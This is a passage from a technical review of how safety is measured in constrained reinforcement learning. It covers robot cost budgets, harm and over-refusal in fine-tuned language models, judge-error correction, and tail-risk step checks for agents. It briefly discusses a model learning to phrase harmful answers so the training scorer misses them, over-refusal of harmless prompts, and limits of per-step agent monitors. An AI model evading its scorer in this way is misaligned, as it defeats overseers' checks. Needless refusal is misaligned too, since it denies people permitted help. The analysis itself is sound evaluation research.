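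A fixed penalty rate is hard to reuse across tasks. PPOCost used the same rate on every task, and its average cost was 1.0 on Humanoid Velocity Level 1 but 150.8 on Point Push Level 1.

### Checking that the budget binds

A budget binds if removing it would let the agent earn a higher return. The simplest check is to train an agent on reward alone and see whether its cost exceeds the budget. On Level 1, PPO trained this way had a cost of 20.2 on Humanoid Height and 15.0 on Walker Pathway, both under the budget of 25. Tomilin and colleagues therefore treat differences between methods on these two tasks as differences in reward alone. The same is true of Walker Pathway Level 2, where PPO had a cost of 21.8.

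All eight methods were safe in these three cases, which raises every safety percentage in the summary table. Without them, PPO would lose both of its wins and all three of its safe results, and Sauté would be safe in three of 21 cases instead of six of 24.

Training more than one reward-only algorithm as a reference reduces the risk of misjudging whether a task requires a trade-off between reward and cost. PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) both ignore cost in their unconstrained forms, but on Humanoid Height Level 1 SAC exceeded the budget and PPO did not. An evaluator who trained only PPO would conclude that the task needs no trade-off, although SAC's result suggests that it does.

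The reference return can also be too low. On Point Goal Level 2, PPO had a return of 30.0, less than half of what FOCOPS achieved within the budget. PPO had no limit on cost, so it had evidently not found the best available policy. The highest return from any agent is therefore a safer reference than the return of a particular unconstrained agent.

Tasks without a binding budget are still useful as a control. If PPO-Lagrangian never exceeds its budget, its multiplier should stay at zero, which makes it equivalent to ordinary PPO. On Humanoid Height Level 1, average cost stayed within the budget for every method whose training Tomilin and colleagues tracked. Yet PPO-Lagrangian finished with a return of 2,793 and PPO with 5,230. Meeting the budget doesn't explain the gap, because PPO met it too. The multiplier may have risen in individual runs or batches, or the gap may come from chance variation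 between the two sets of runs.

If the budget does not bind, the evaluator can lower it below the reference agent's cost or redesign the task. In Point Circle Level 3, reward and cost conflict because the circle that earns the most reward lies outside the boundary. In one plotted episode, PPO stayed outside the boundary throughout, while CRPO followed a tighter loop inside it.

### What a cost of 25 means

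A cost budget of 25 allows very different amounts of unsafe behaviour from task to task. Episodes last 200 steps in Reacher Reach and 2,000 in Humanoid Velocity, so if every unsafe step cost 1, the budget would allow violations in 12.5 per cent of steps in Reacher Reach and 1.25 per cent in Humanoid Velocity. In Point Circle Level 3, PPO's average cost was 99.4. If PPO typically spent the whole episode outside the boundary, as it did in the plotted episode, the budget allows about a quarter of an episode out of bounds.

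The measured cost also differs from the one in the formal problem. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint as

$$C^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c_t\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]\le d\quad\text{for every starting state }s$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their experiments use $\gamma=0.99$, so a cost of 1 counts as about 0.37 after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 500. The results tables, however, give undiscounted costs averaged over episodes.

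Removing the discount makes the test stricter. An agent with a constant cost of 0.25 per step has a discounted cost of about 25 over 1,000 steps, which just meets the definition, but its undiscounted cost is 250. Training is closer to the undiscounted cost than the definition implies, because the multiplier and penalty updates compare cost with the budget divided by the episode length.

Averaging over starting states makes the test more lenient. A robot with a cost of 0 from half its starting states and 45 from the other half averages 22.5 and passes, although it breaks the formal constraint half the time. To test the constraint as written, an evaluator could save a set of starting states, run many episodes from each, and report the share of states with an average cost above the budget.

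It is unclear which episodes the results come from. The paper's main text describes 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but an appendix describes the reported figures as sums from training episodes. The difference could matter because agents usually act more randomly during training than during evaluation.

### Episodes that end early

A robot can also meet a cost budget by falling over, like the hopping robot in Eckel and colleagues' example. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 every tenth step accumulates 100 over 1,000 steps, but only 20 if it falls at step 200 and the episode ends. It then appears to be within budget, even though it was just as dangerous while upright.

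In CRAX, episodes end when a humanoid, walker or spider leaves a set range of heights, or when the walker leaves a set range of angles. Walker Pathway adds a cost for falling, which reduces the advantage of falling early but may not remove it. On that task, FOCOPS had costs of 6.2, 6.8 and 6.3 at Levels 1, 2 and 3, and its return at each level was less than a fifth of the best safe return. CRPO had similarly steady costs and low returns. Hazards become much denser from Level 1 to Level 3, so a robot that walked the whole path would probably incur more cost at the higher levels. Steady costs are more consistent with a robot that falls near the start. Episode lengths would show whether this happened, but the results table lists only return and cost.

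Some algorithms stop an episode once its cost exceeds the limit. Ji and colleagues tested such methods and note that some of the reported costs are exactly 25.00 as a result. These costs aren't comparable with the cost of an agent that ran to the end, because they leave out whatever the robot would have done in the remaining time.

To correct for this, the evaluator can run test episodes to their full length whatever happens, if the simulator allows it. Otherwise, cost per step and the share of episodes that end in a fall show whether a low total cost comes from careful behaviour or a short run. When the harm is the fall itself, the evaluator can also count falls over a fixed number of steps. A robot that falls every 100 steps and one that falls every 1,000 steps both have one fall per episode, but over 5 million steps the first falls 50,000 times and the second 5,000 times.

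### Changing the budget

Tomilin and colleagues tested budgets of 15, 25 and 35 with only one method, PPO-Lagrangian, which adapted to the different limits in all eight tasks. Tightening the budget lost much more return than loosening it gained, as expected when an agent uses its budget on the most rewarding risks first. In the shortcut gridworld, reducing the budget from 1 to 0 lost six points, while raising it from 1 to 2 gained only three.

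It helps to space budgets more closely at the strict end, where return changes fastest. Three budgets can show that the curve bends but not where. They also can't show whether another method's curve would cross it, and P3O and FOCOPS, the methods with the most wins, have no budget sweep.

PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than SAC-Lagrangian on Point Goal and on a speed-limit task for a four-legged robot, but it used most of its cost budget on both, while SAC-Lagrangian's costs were only 5.4 and 0.4. SAC-Lagrangian may be the weaker method, or it may have stopped at a more cautious point on an equally good curve of return against cost. Only a sweep that brings both methods to similar costs could distinguish these explanations.

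Low return at a strict limit can also come from poor learning. Agents that Tomilin and colleagues trained directly on Walker Pathway Level 3 were overly cautious and left much of the budget unused. Agents that started from a policy trained without a constraint made better use of the budget. The same approach failed on Reacher Reach, where every method except FOCOPS exceeded the budget after the switch to constrained training. A trade-off curve from one training procedure may therefore overstate how much return an agent must give up to be safe.

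### Learning from camera images

In the results so far, CRAX agents received measurements such as joint positions and distances to nearby hazards. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel images. One camera was on the robot and another filmed it from outside.

On five of the eight Level 1 tasks, no method, including PPO, learned anything useful from images. Those tasks can't test safety from images yet, since a robot that hasn't learned its task may keep its cost low just by doing very little. On the other three, Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, every method earned less reward with the onboard camera than with measurements, and even less with the outside camera. No method learned to push the block using the outside camera.

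Safety also became less reliable. Results varied more between seeds, and the constrained methods gave up reward without consistently meeting the budget, particularly with the outside camera. A trade-off curve obtained with direct measurements therefore poorly predicts how a robot that has to find hazards with a camera will perform.

### Swept curves and cost tails in SHAPO

*SHAPO*, also from June 2026, proposes changing the training update to reduce harm during learning. Before each update, the algorithm finds a slightly altered policy with worse predicted performance. It then calculates the direction of improvement at that policy and applies it to the original one. This is meant to make the agent pessimistic where it has little data.

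A simple case shows the effect. Suppose actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $A$ is an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the average action. The ordinary update from an action $a$ has size $|A|\,|a|$. With a perturbation of size $\rho$, it becomes

$$|A|\,|\Delta|\,\exp\left(\frac{a^2-\Delta^2}{2}\right)$$

where $|\Delta|$ is $|a|-\rho$ for a bad action and $|a|+\rho$ for a good one. With $\rho=0.1$, a bad action three standard deviations from the mean has about 30 per cent more influence than usual, and an equally rare good action has about 24 per cent less. For actions one standard deviation from the mean, the change is only about 1 per cent. The agent therefore reacts strongly to rare mistakes and cautiously to rare successes.

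The experiments add this change to four existing methods and use five seeds. Two tasks come from Safety Gym, with a budget of 10 instead of 25. In the other two, a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker must run without falling. The change improved return, safety or both across these tasks. Applying a similar change only to the part of the agent that predicts future results did not make exploration safer, which suggests that the benefit comes from the policy update.

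The return-cost curves come from varying the multiplier's starting value in a Lagrangian method with PID control. The modified version had the better trade-off at every starting value. Unlike in a budget sweep, the budget stays fixed, and the starting multiplier controls how cautious the agent is early in training. On the Safety Gym tasks, the safety measure is also the cost rate over all of training. The curves are therefore good evidence about harm during learning, but they don't show what return a finished agent could earn under a stricter budget.

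*SHAPO* also compares the upper ends of the cost distributions, which the CRAX results leave out. Both the original and modified methods reduced average cost, but only the modified ones consistently reduced the high-cost tail. This reduction appeared at the 95th percentile for the four-legged robot and at the 80th for the walker, whose 95th percentile stayed near 1.

Each fall counts as one violation in these tasks. If a fall also ends the episode, as is standard for these robots, an episode's cost cannot exceed 1. The 95th percentile of cost then depends only on how often the robot falls, and a value near 1 means that it still fell in roughly 5 per cent of episodes or more. Fewer falls are an improvement, but a cost capped at 1 does not show how severe the worst episodes are.

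## Fine-tuned language models measured on helpfulness, harm and refusal

A person or another model has to decide what counts as harm in a language model's answers, whereas a simulator can record every step a robot spends in a hazard.

### Scoring helpfulness and harm separately

In the simplest version of the setting, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. A reward model scores how helpful the response is, and a cost model or judge scores how harmful it is. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The standard assumption is that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

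$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Adding 5 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. A cost model trained only on such comparisons therefore has no natural zero, and any budget on its average would be arbitrary. Labels that mark individual responses as harmful or harmless can fix the zero point.

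Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a model on scores learned from people's preferences. *Safe RLHF* (Josef Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduced separate reward and cost models for helpfulness and harm, both learned from human preferences. It uses a Lagrangian method to maximise average reward while limiting average cost. An evaluator can then plot helpfulness against harm to see the trade-off between them, which a single combined score would hide.

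In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object to limiting only the average cost. Good results can offset bad ones even more easily in language models than in robot control, because a cost model's scores can be negative. A very safe response with a cost of −5 cancels a harmful one with a cost of 5. Mean cost also no longer puts an upper bound on CVaR, since that bound holds only when costs are never negative.

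### Why harmless prompts belong in the test

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful prompts. A test therefore also needs harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, measured both rates for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text. The test used 1,037 adversarial prompts and 100 harmless but risky-looking queries from the MOSSBench benchmark.

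| Model | Harm on adversarial prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.1% | 3% |
| Original model with an instruction to decline harmful requests | 5.0% | 25% |
| Model trained with Han's method, average of three runs | 4.8% | 4% |

On the harm measure, a one-line instruction did almost as well as training, but it also made the model refuse a quarter of the harmless queries (over-refusal column).

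The choice of harmless prompts also affects the measured refusal rate. The instructed model refused only 7.3 per cent of a pooled set of 400 harmless queries. The pool appears from the numbers to include the 100 queries from MOSSBench, in which case the model refused only about four of the other 300. None of Han's trained models refused any of 300 general questions from another benchmark, MMBench, so an evaluation that used only such questions would have found no over-refusal.

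A hundred queries is a small sample for estimating an over-refusal rate. If a model refuses four of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 per cent.

A model that rarely refuses harmless prompts can still give unhelpful answers, so a complete test also scores helpfulness on those prompts. Han used a usefulness score in training, but the held-out results cover harm, over-refusal and accuracy on MMBench.

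### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary and colleagues were early to apply CVaR to RLHF. Their method, Risk-Averse RLHF, first trains on whole batches of responses so that the model also learns from successful ones, then gradually narrows each batch to the responses with the lowest rewards. They tested it on GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, comparing it with supervised fine-tuning and ordinary RLHF. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, or continue online comments and other text without toxicity. Separate classifiers for sentiment and toxicity scored the results.

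In the GPT-2 plots, the risk-averse model scored higher than ordinary RLHF across the range of prompts, and its advantage was clearest on the most negative or toxic ones. However, the sentiment score does not measure whether a continuation fits its prompt. One prompt was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at the words "The acting". Ordinary RLHF's continuation scored −1.50. The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which contradicted the review but scored 0.69. Positive tone is also not the same as helpfulness or safety, and a negative film review does no harm. The toxicity tasks are closer to a safety test, but they ask the model to continue existing text, so they do not measure whether it refuses harmless requests.

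Chaudhary and colleagues select the worst responses from a batch that covers many prompts, so difficult prompts can fill the tail. An evaluator could instead calculate CVaR for each prompt separately and then average over prompts. Suppose a model's responses always have a cost of 10 on one of 100 prompts and 0 on the rest. Pooling all the responses gives a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1, while averaging the CVaRs of the individual prompts gives 0.1, because the other 99 are zero. The pooled figure is never lower than the averaged one, and it is the better choice when the concern is a rare prompt that reliably produces harm.

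In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) combine a tail measure with separate reward and cost. Their earlier method penalised drift from a reference model, and this one adds a limit on harm. It first aligns the model with the reward, then adjusts it to meet the cost limit. They argue that Safe RLHF and a later stepwise method, SACPO, control only average harm, and that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful responses. They report high helpfulness and fewer rare, severely harmful responses on text generation and multi-turn conversations.

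The method applies the risk measure at every token, which is stricter than applying it once to the whole response. Suppose a response has two points at which harm with a cost of 1 can occur, each with an independent probability of 10 per cent. Applying CVaR at α = 0.1 at each point assumes the worst both times and gives a total of 2. Applying it once to the whole response gives 1.1, because the chance of a total of 2 is only 1 per cent. The token-level risk setting used in training therefore does not predict the CVaR of finished responses, and the evaluator has to measure that separately. The evaluator should also check for over-refusal, since a stricter measure may make the model more cautious with harmless requests.

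### Asking one model for different risk levels

Each of these methods fixes the degree of caution during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes α as an input, so a user can request more caution without retraining. A small network turns α into five weights, which set the mix of five learned adjustments added to the model's attention layers, the layers that combine information from different parts of the text.

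They trained the model at α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 responses and averaged the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction α, which at α = 0.2 means the worst 13 responses. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on a set of prompts covering 19 categories of harm. The scores are negated costs, so higher is safer.

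| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, trained at the tested α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| One model with α as an input | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

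Liu and colleagues compare the single model with separate models, each trained for one of the tested levels. The single model comes within 0.04 of the separate models at each level, including levels it was not trained on, so it loses very little by covering the whole range.

The rising scores do not show that the input controls the model's behaviour. The requested α and the α used for scoring change together from column to column, and a CVaR score rises with α even when the responses stay the same. The original model has no risk setting, and its scores rise too. A model trained only at α = 0.1 scores within 0.06 of the single model in every column, well inside the spread of about 0.2 between training runs, so the single model could get almost the same scores by ignoring its input and always behaving as if α were 0.1.

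A proper test changes only the requested risk level and keeps the scoring level fixed. Liu and colleagues did this with scoring at α = 0.2 and found that the worst responses changed broadly steadily, with small reversals between neighbouring settings. This is better evidence that the requested level has an effect, but it does not show how much harm a user should expect at a given setting, because α specifies a share of responses, not an amount of harm. A user who needs harm below a limit has to measure it at several settings and choose among them.

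The table also gives little reason to choose any setting other than the most cautious one. Training at α = 0.1 produces a higher score than training at 0.9, even when the scoring uses the worst 80 per cent of responses. Liu and colleagues justify higher values of α by arguing that excessive caution can make a model less helpful, but the score measures only harm. Without a helpfulness score and a set of harmless prompts, the results cannot show how much cautious training reduces helpfulness.

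Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger models. For Pythia-2.8B, all 28 harm scores of the original model, the same model with a risk instruction, and the five models trained at fixed levels are exactly 0.05 higher than for Pythia-70M. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all 20 scores of the fixed-level models are 0.11 or 0.12 higher. Independent training runs on models of such different sizes would normally vary much more, so these results need an explanation before anyone relies on them, and they are weak evidence that the method works at larger scales.

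### Separate budgets for harm and over-refusal

Han trains a language model with two budgets, which limit how often it gives harmful help on harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones. The method builds on GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. Another model scores the responses, and each budget has its own Lagrange multiplier. An operator can understand both budgets without knowing anything about the scoring model.

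With both budgets at 10 per cent, the obvious version of this method barely worked, because a scorer that ranks responses well can still get their average wrong. Han's scorer, an open model with 4 billion parameters, estimated a refusal rate of 18 per cent on harmless training prompts where the judge found 2 per cent. If $\varepsilon$ is the budget and $b$ is the amount by which the scorer overstates the true rate, a multiplier that settles between its limits holds the true rate at

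$$h=\varepsilon-b$$

For refusal this is $0.10 - 0.16 = -0.06$, or −6 per cent, a rate no model can reach. The refusal multiplier kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing, while the harm budget pushed it towards refusing.

Han corrected the averages with about 200 labelled training responses for each question. The correction changes the scorer's probabilities without reversing their order, and it applies only to the penalty and the budget check. The table shows averages over three training runs.

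| Training | Harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no budgets | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets with the original scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets with the corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Han says the reduction in harm came with no increase in refusals of harmless queries. These averages suggest that over-refusal rises slightly along with safety, but the increase is fewer than three queries in a hundred and could be chance.

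GRPO can also disable a budget because it usually divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. On a harmful prompt, the reward with a multiplier $\lambda$ is $1-(1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the scorer's probability of harm. Raising $\lambda$ increases the reward differences between responses and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the division cancels the increase. In runs with this division, the multiplier rose above 3, but harm was 10.2 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent without a budget. The results in the table use a version that scales reward and penalty separately before combining them.

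Han also varied the harm budget, which comes closer to giving a trade-off curve. These runs used a different scorer, called Jev. Budgets of 20, 10 and 5 per cent gave harm rates of 12.0, 7.6 and 6.5 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent without a budget. The 20 per cent budget did not bind by the end of training, and the 5 per cent budget had still not been met when training stopped after 80 steps. Over-refusal stayed between 2 and 4 per cent throughout.

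The sweep used one training run per budget. When Han repeated the 10 per cent budget with three seeds, harm was 5.7, 4.6 and 0.2 points lower than in the matching runs without a budget. The 1.1-point gap between the two tightest budgets is small compared with that variation.

A harm rate also depends on the prompts used to measure it. The corrected method's rate rose from 4.8 per cent to 12.8 per cent on HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in specially designed images. This was still lower than ordinary GRPO's 28.9 per cent on the same benchmark.

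### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge makes two kinds of error. It misses some harmful responses, and it flags some harmless ones. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's responses are harmful. The judge flags 90 per cent of these, which is its sensitivity, and 3 per cent of the harmless ones, which is its false-positive rate. The measured harm rate is

$$0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.03=0.0474$$

or 4.7 per cent, more than twice the true rate. Only 38 per cent of the flagged responses are harmful. The false alarms outnumber the real cases because harmless responses are so much more common.

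If $m$ is the measured rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat h=\frac{m-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.0474-0.03}{0.90-0.03}=0.02$$

Judge error also makes improvements look smaller. A second model with a true harm rate of 1 per cent would have a measured rate of 3.9 per cent, so halving the true harm rate would reduce the measured rate by less than a fifth.

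The corrected harm rate is accurate only if the error rates used to calculate it are accurate. If the true false-positive rate is 3 per cent, assuming 2 per cent gives a corrected harm rate of 3.1 per cent, and assuming 4 per cent gives 0.9 per cent. Checking 200 harmless responses by hand leaves a standard error of 1.2 percentage points on a 3 per cent false-positive rate, which is enough to produce errors of this size. When harm is rare, most hand-labelling should therefore go into harmless responses. A corrected rate below zero is a sign that the assumed false-positive rate is too high or the sample is too small.

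Published audits often give precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, instead of the false-positive rate. One person labelled 200 responses for Han without seeing the judges' labels. The main judge had a precision of 0.81 and a sensitivity of 0.72 against this person's labels. The judge labelled 9.9 per cent of the pool harmful, so the corrected rate is $9.9\times0.81/0.72$, or about 11.1 per cent, close to the annotator's 11.2.

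A judge's precision measured on one model cannot be applied to a safer model, because precision falls as harm becomes rarer. In the worked example, the judge has a precision of 88 per cent when a fifth of responses are harmful. Applying that figure to the model with 2 per cent harm would give a corrected estimate of 4.6 per cent. Sensitivity and false-positive rate are more stable, but they can change with the style of the responses, so the evaluator should check a labelled sample from each model.

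Han's results for one pair of models, both trained with a 10 per cent harm budget, show how much the choice of judge can matter.

| Source of the harm rate | Original scorer in training | Corrected scorer in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads only the text | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Judge that also sees the image | 20.8% | 12.6% |
| Estimate from the annotator's labels | 13.6% | 8.2% |

The corrected scorer rates the same model as safer in every row, so the comparison is reliable. That model's harm rate is below 10 per cent with some judges but not with others. The judge that sees images gives higher rates, but these are less credible because the annotator agreed with only 54 per cent of its "harmful" labels.

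Random scoring errors affect tail measures more than averages. Suppose every response has a true cost of 0 and the cost model adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The mean cost is still about 0, but the CVaR at α = 0.2 is about 1.4, because the worst fifth consists of the responses whose scores the noise raised most. Rescoring the selected responses with an independent judge removes this inflation, but it cannot find harmful responses that the cost model ranked as safe.

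### When the training scorer also grades the test

Training against a scorer removes the harm that the scorer can detect. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 20 per cent of prompts and the scorer detects nine in ten of those responses, so that detected harm is 18 per cent and undetected harm is 2 per cent. If training reduces detected harm to 1 per cent and leaves undetected harm unchanged, the measured rate falls from 18 to 1 per cent, while the true rate falls from 20 to 3 per cent.

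The usual correction divides the measured harm rate by the scorer's old sensitivity of nine in ten, which gives 1.1 per cent. This is too low because the scorer detects only one in three of the harmful new responses. The true rate could even rise if the model learns to phrase harmful answers in ways that the scorer misses.

Because Liu and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for their main harm scores, they also used a separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, to rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10. The single model still easily beat the prompted and interpolated alternatives, but Gemma's ratings showed larger differences among the best models. At α = 0.2, its ratings favoured the separately trained model over the single model in 56.4 per cent of comparisons, although their cost scores differed by only 0.04.

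Han kept the main judge out of the reward but used its labels to correct the scorer, so training and testing were not fully independent. To check how much this mattered, Han made a separate correction with labels from Llama-3.3-70B. In the version tested, harm was 6.6 per cent with the Llama labels and 6.1 per cent with the judge's labels, so the shared judge explains little of the improvement.

It is safest to reserve one judge model for the final test and check its scores against human labels on the trained model's responses. A judge from a different model family is less likely to make the same errors as the scorer used in training, but only comparison with human labels can show whether it does.

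### Answer rate against error

A language model can also limit harm by answering only when it is likely to be right. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, study this for specialised models in settings such as hospitals and law firms. Their method decides which answers to release, without changing the model's training. The resulting curve shows the share of questions answered at each limit on errors among the released answers.

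For each question, the model generates five answers, takes the majority choice, and uses the level of agreement as its confidence. The method tests 15 confidence thresholds at once, each starting with an imaginary stake of 1. Whenever a threshold would release an answer, its stake is multiplied by $1+\lambda\alpha$ if the answer is correct and by $1-\lambda(1-\alpha)$ if it is wrong, where α here is the error limit and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the threshold's true error rate were at or above the limit, the stake would not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 150 would be at most 1 in 150. The method uses the most permissive threshold whose stake reaches 150.

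| Error limit | GSM8K: answered | GSM8K: errors | MedQA: answered | MedQA: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% | None | – |
| 10% | 94.4% | 3.8% | None | – |
| 15% | 99.0% | 5.0% | 29.4% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 5.0% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 5.0% | 63.9% | 19.0% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 5.0% | 82.1% | 25.7% |

GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the model gets 5.0 per cent of them wrong if it answers everything. It could therefore answer every question and stay within a 10 per cent error limit. Some questions still go unanswered at that limit only because the answers must be proved safe to release. MedQA consists of medical licensing questions, on which the model tested has an overall error rate of 31.5 per cent.

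Khosravi and Huo report that no valid threshold exists for MedQA at limits of 5 or 10 per cent. In their comparison with other methods, however, LTT answered 24.3 per cent of the MedQA questions with an error rate of 6.9 per cent, working with a 20 per cent limit. This suggests that a group of answers reliable enough for the 10 per cent limit existed, but Khosravi and Huo's method did not approve a threshold that selected it.

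Proving that a threshold meets a strict limit also takes a lot of data. Under the betting rule, a threshold needs roughly 1,800 correct answers in a row to reach 150 at a 5 per cent limit. The GSM8K test had 1,055 questions, which the experiment repeated 30 times in shuffled order. The answer rate of 71.7 per cent therefore depends on repeated questions. An operator who receives new questions would have to wait longer and might not get the same result.

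In these experiments, Khosravi and Huo identify errors with exact checks, such as comparing a number with the known answer, and leave language-model judges out of scope. With a judge that wrongly marked 3 per cent of correct answers as errors, even a flawless model would have a measured error rate of about 3 per cent, and the method would almost never approve an answer under a 2 per cent error limit.

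## Language-model agents in multi-step tasks and high-stakes choices

An agent built on a language model calls tools, reads the results and acts again, so it can do harm through its actions as well as its text. Some of these actions, such as deleting files or sending money, can't be undone. Small risks also add up over a run. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule, a run of 50 steps has about a 40 per cent chance of breaking at least one.

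### Finished and safe on the same run

An agent can finish its task and still break a rule on the way, so separate rates for success and safety don't show how often it does both. For example, two agents could each finish 70 of 100 runs and stay safe in 80, but differ in how many runs they finish safely.

| | A: safe | A: unsafe | B: safe | B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 70 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
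| Not finished | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

All of A's finished runs are safe, while two in seven of B's are not. In general, if $s$ is the share of runs that finish and $q$ the share that are safe, the share $j$ that are both can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\;s+q-1)\;\le\; j\;\le\;\min(s,q)$$

Only scoring both on the same run shows where in this range an agent falls.

SafePlan-Bench tests the safety of household task plans that language models write for a simulated robot. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, check both the individual actions and the state of the home at the end. For example, a robot that cooks a meal but leaves the stove on has finished its task and created a fire hazard. They found language-model judges unreliable, so they use fixed rules that link actions and object states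 to eight types of hazard.

They report the share of plans that are safe, the share that finish the task, and the share of finished plans that are safe. Multiplying the last two gives the share of plans that are both finished and safe. Their percentages are consistent with a test of 199 tasks, so one can recover the full counts.

| Planner | Finished, safe | Finished, unsafe | Unfinished, safe | Unfinished, unsafe |
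|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with examples in the prompt | 110 | 22 | 57 | 10 |
| GPT-4 with LLM-Planner | 108 | 12 | 71 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, world-model training | 125 | 17 | 53 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA training | 135 | 11 | 43 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Safe-Align | 139 | 6 | 52 | 2 |

World-model training and LoRA training are two ways of fine-tuning a model on household tasks. Each produced 178 safe plans, and they produced 142 and 146 finished plans, respectively. But LoRA training produced ten more plans that were both safe and finished.

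LLM-Planner, another way of prompting GPT-4, raised the share of safe plans from 84 to 90 per cent, but the number of plans both finished and safe fell by two, while 14 more were safe but unfinished. The number finished and safe is also not enough by itself, because it ranks the first planner above LLM-Planner even though the first made 32 unsafe plans and LLM-Planner made 20. A trade-off plot can show both differences by putting the share of runs finished and safe on the performance axis and the share of all runs that are unsafe on the safety axis.

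Huang and colleagues' method, Safe-Align, trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe action sequences. Their main result is an improvement over GPT-4 of 8.55 to 15.22 percentage points in the share of finished tasks that were completed safely. An agent can raise that share by leaving risky tasks unfinished, but Safe-Align did not get its result this way. The Llama-3-8B version that achieved it finished 136 tasks safely, compared with 110 and 108 for the GPT-4 planners.

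Huang and colleagues also built a larger set of 2,027 hazardous tasks, on which GPT-4's plans were safe about 83 per cent of the time. They report no success rate for that set, so a planner that did very little could score well. Across their tests, hazards in the final state were much more common than unsafe actions, so a monitor that checked only individual actions would miss most violations.

Even when a plan is safe, the robot must also execute it safely. Gao and colleagues point out that a gripper can close without securing a cup, and that a robot can make the correct washing motion and still leave the cup dirty. Vision-language-action models map camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions, so they need both the cost signals used in the control benchmarks and a check that the robot carried out the instruction. SafeVLA applies the constrained Markov decision process to such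 a model by training it under a constraint on safety cost.

### One safety budget for a whole run

Software agents need a similar cost signal for their tool calls. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives each step a cost and adds up the costs over the run. Its method, TAS, combines a score from fixed rules with one from a language model that sees the context. Under the rules alone, a low-risk read costs 0.4, a medium-risk write costs 2.6, and a critical-risk message to an outside address costs at least 39. One such message exceeds the run's budget of 20, but eight medium-risk writes do too, so a long, harmless task can use up the budget.

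Before each step, TAS samples 200 possible outputs for the proposed action and sorts their costs from lowest to highest. It then averages the 11 highest and compares the result with what is left of the budget:

$$\sum_{k=190}^{200} w_k\,c_{(k)}\;\le\; 20-C_t,\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{k/200}}{\sum_{j=190}^{200}e^{j/200}}$$

Here $c_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest sampled cost and $C_t$ is the cost so far. If the estimate is too high, TAS rejects the action and tries another. After repeated failures, it ends the run with a fixed safe reply.

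The weights are meant to emphasise the most extreme outcomes, but the largest weight is only 5 per cent above the smallest. The estimate is therefore close to ordinary CVaR over the worst 5 per cent, and equal weights would lower it by at most about 2.5 per cent. But when Pan and colleagues removed the weighting, the success rate of one type of attack on GPT-4o rose from 40 to 68 per cent. Such a small change in the estimate can hardly explain the rise, so something else probably differed in the comparison as well.

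The check also covers only the next step, not the whole run. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of a cost of 60 and no cost otherwise. The average over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is 12, which is below the budget of 20, so each step passes. But over 20 steps, about 18 per cent of runs incur the cost of 60 at least once, and the CVaR of the whole run's cost at α = 0.05 is at least 60.

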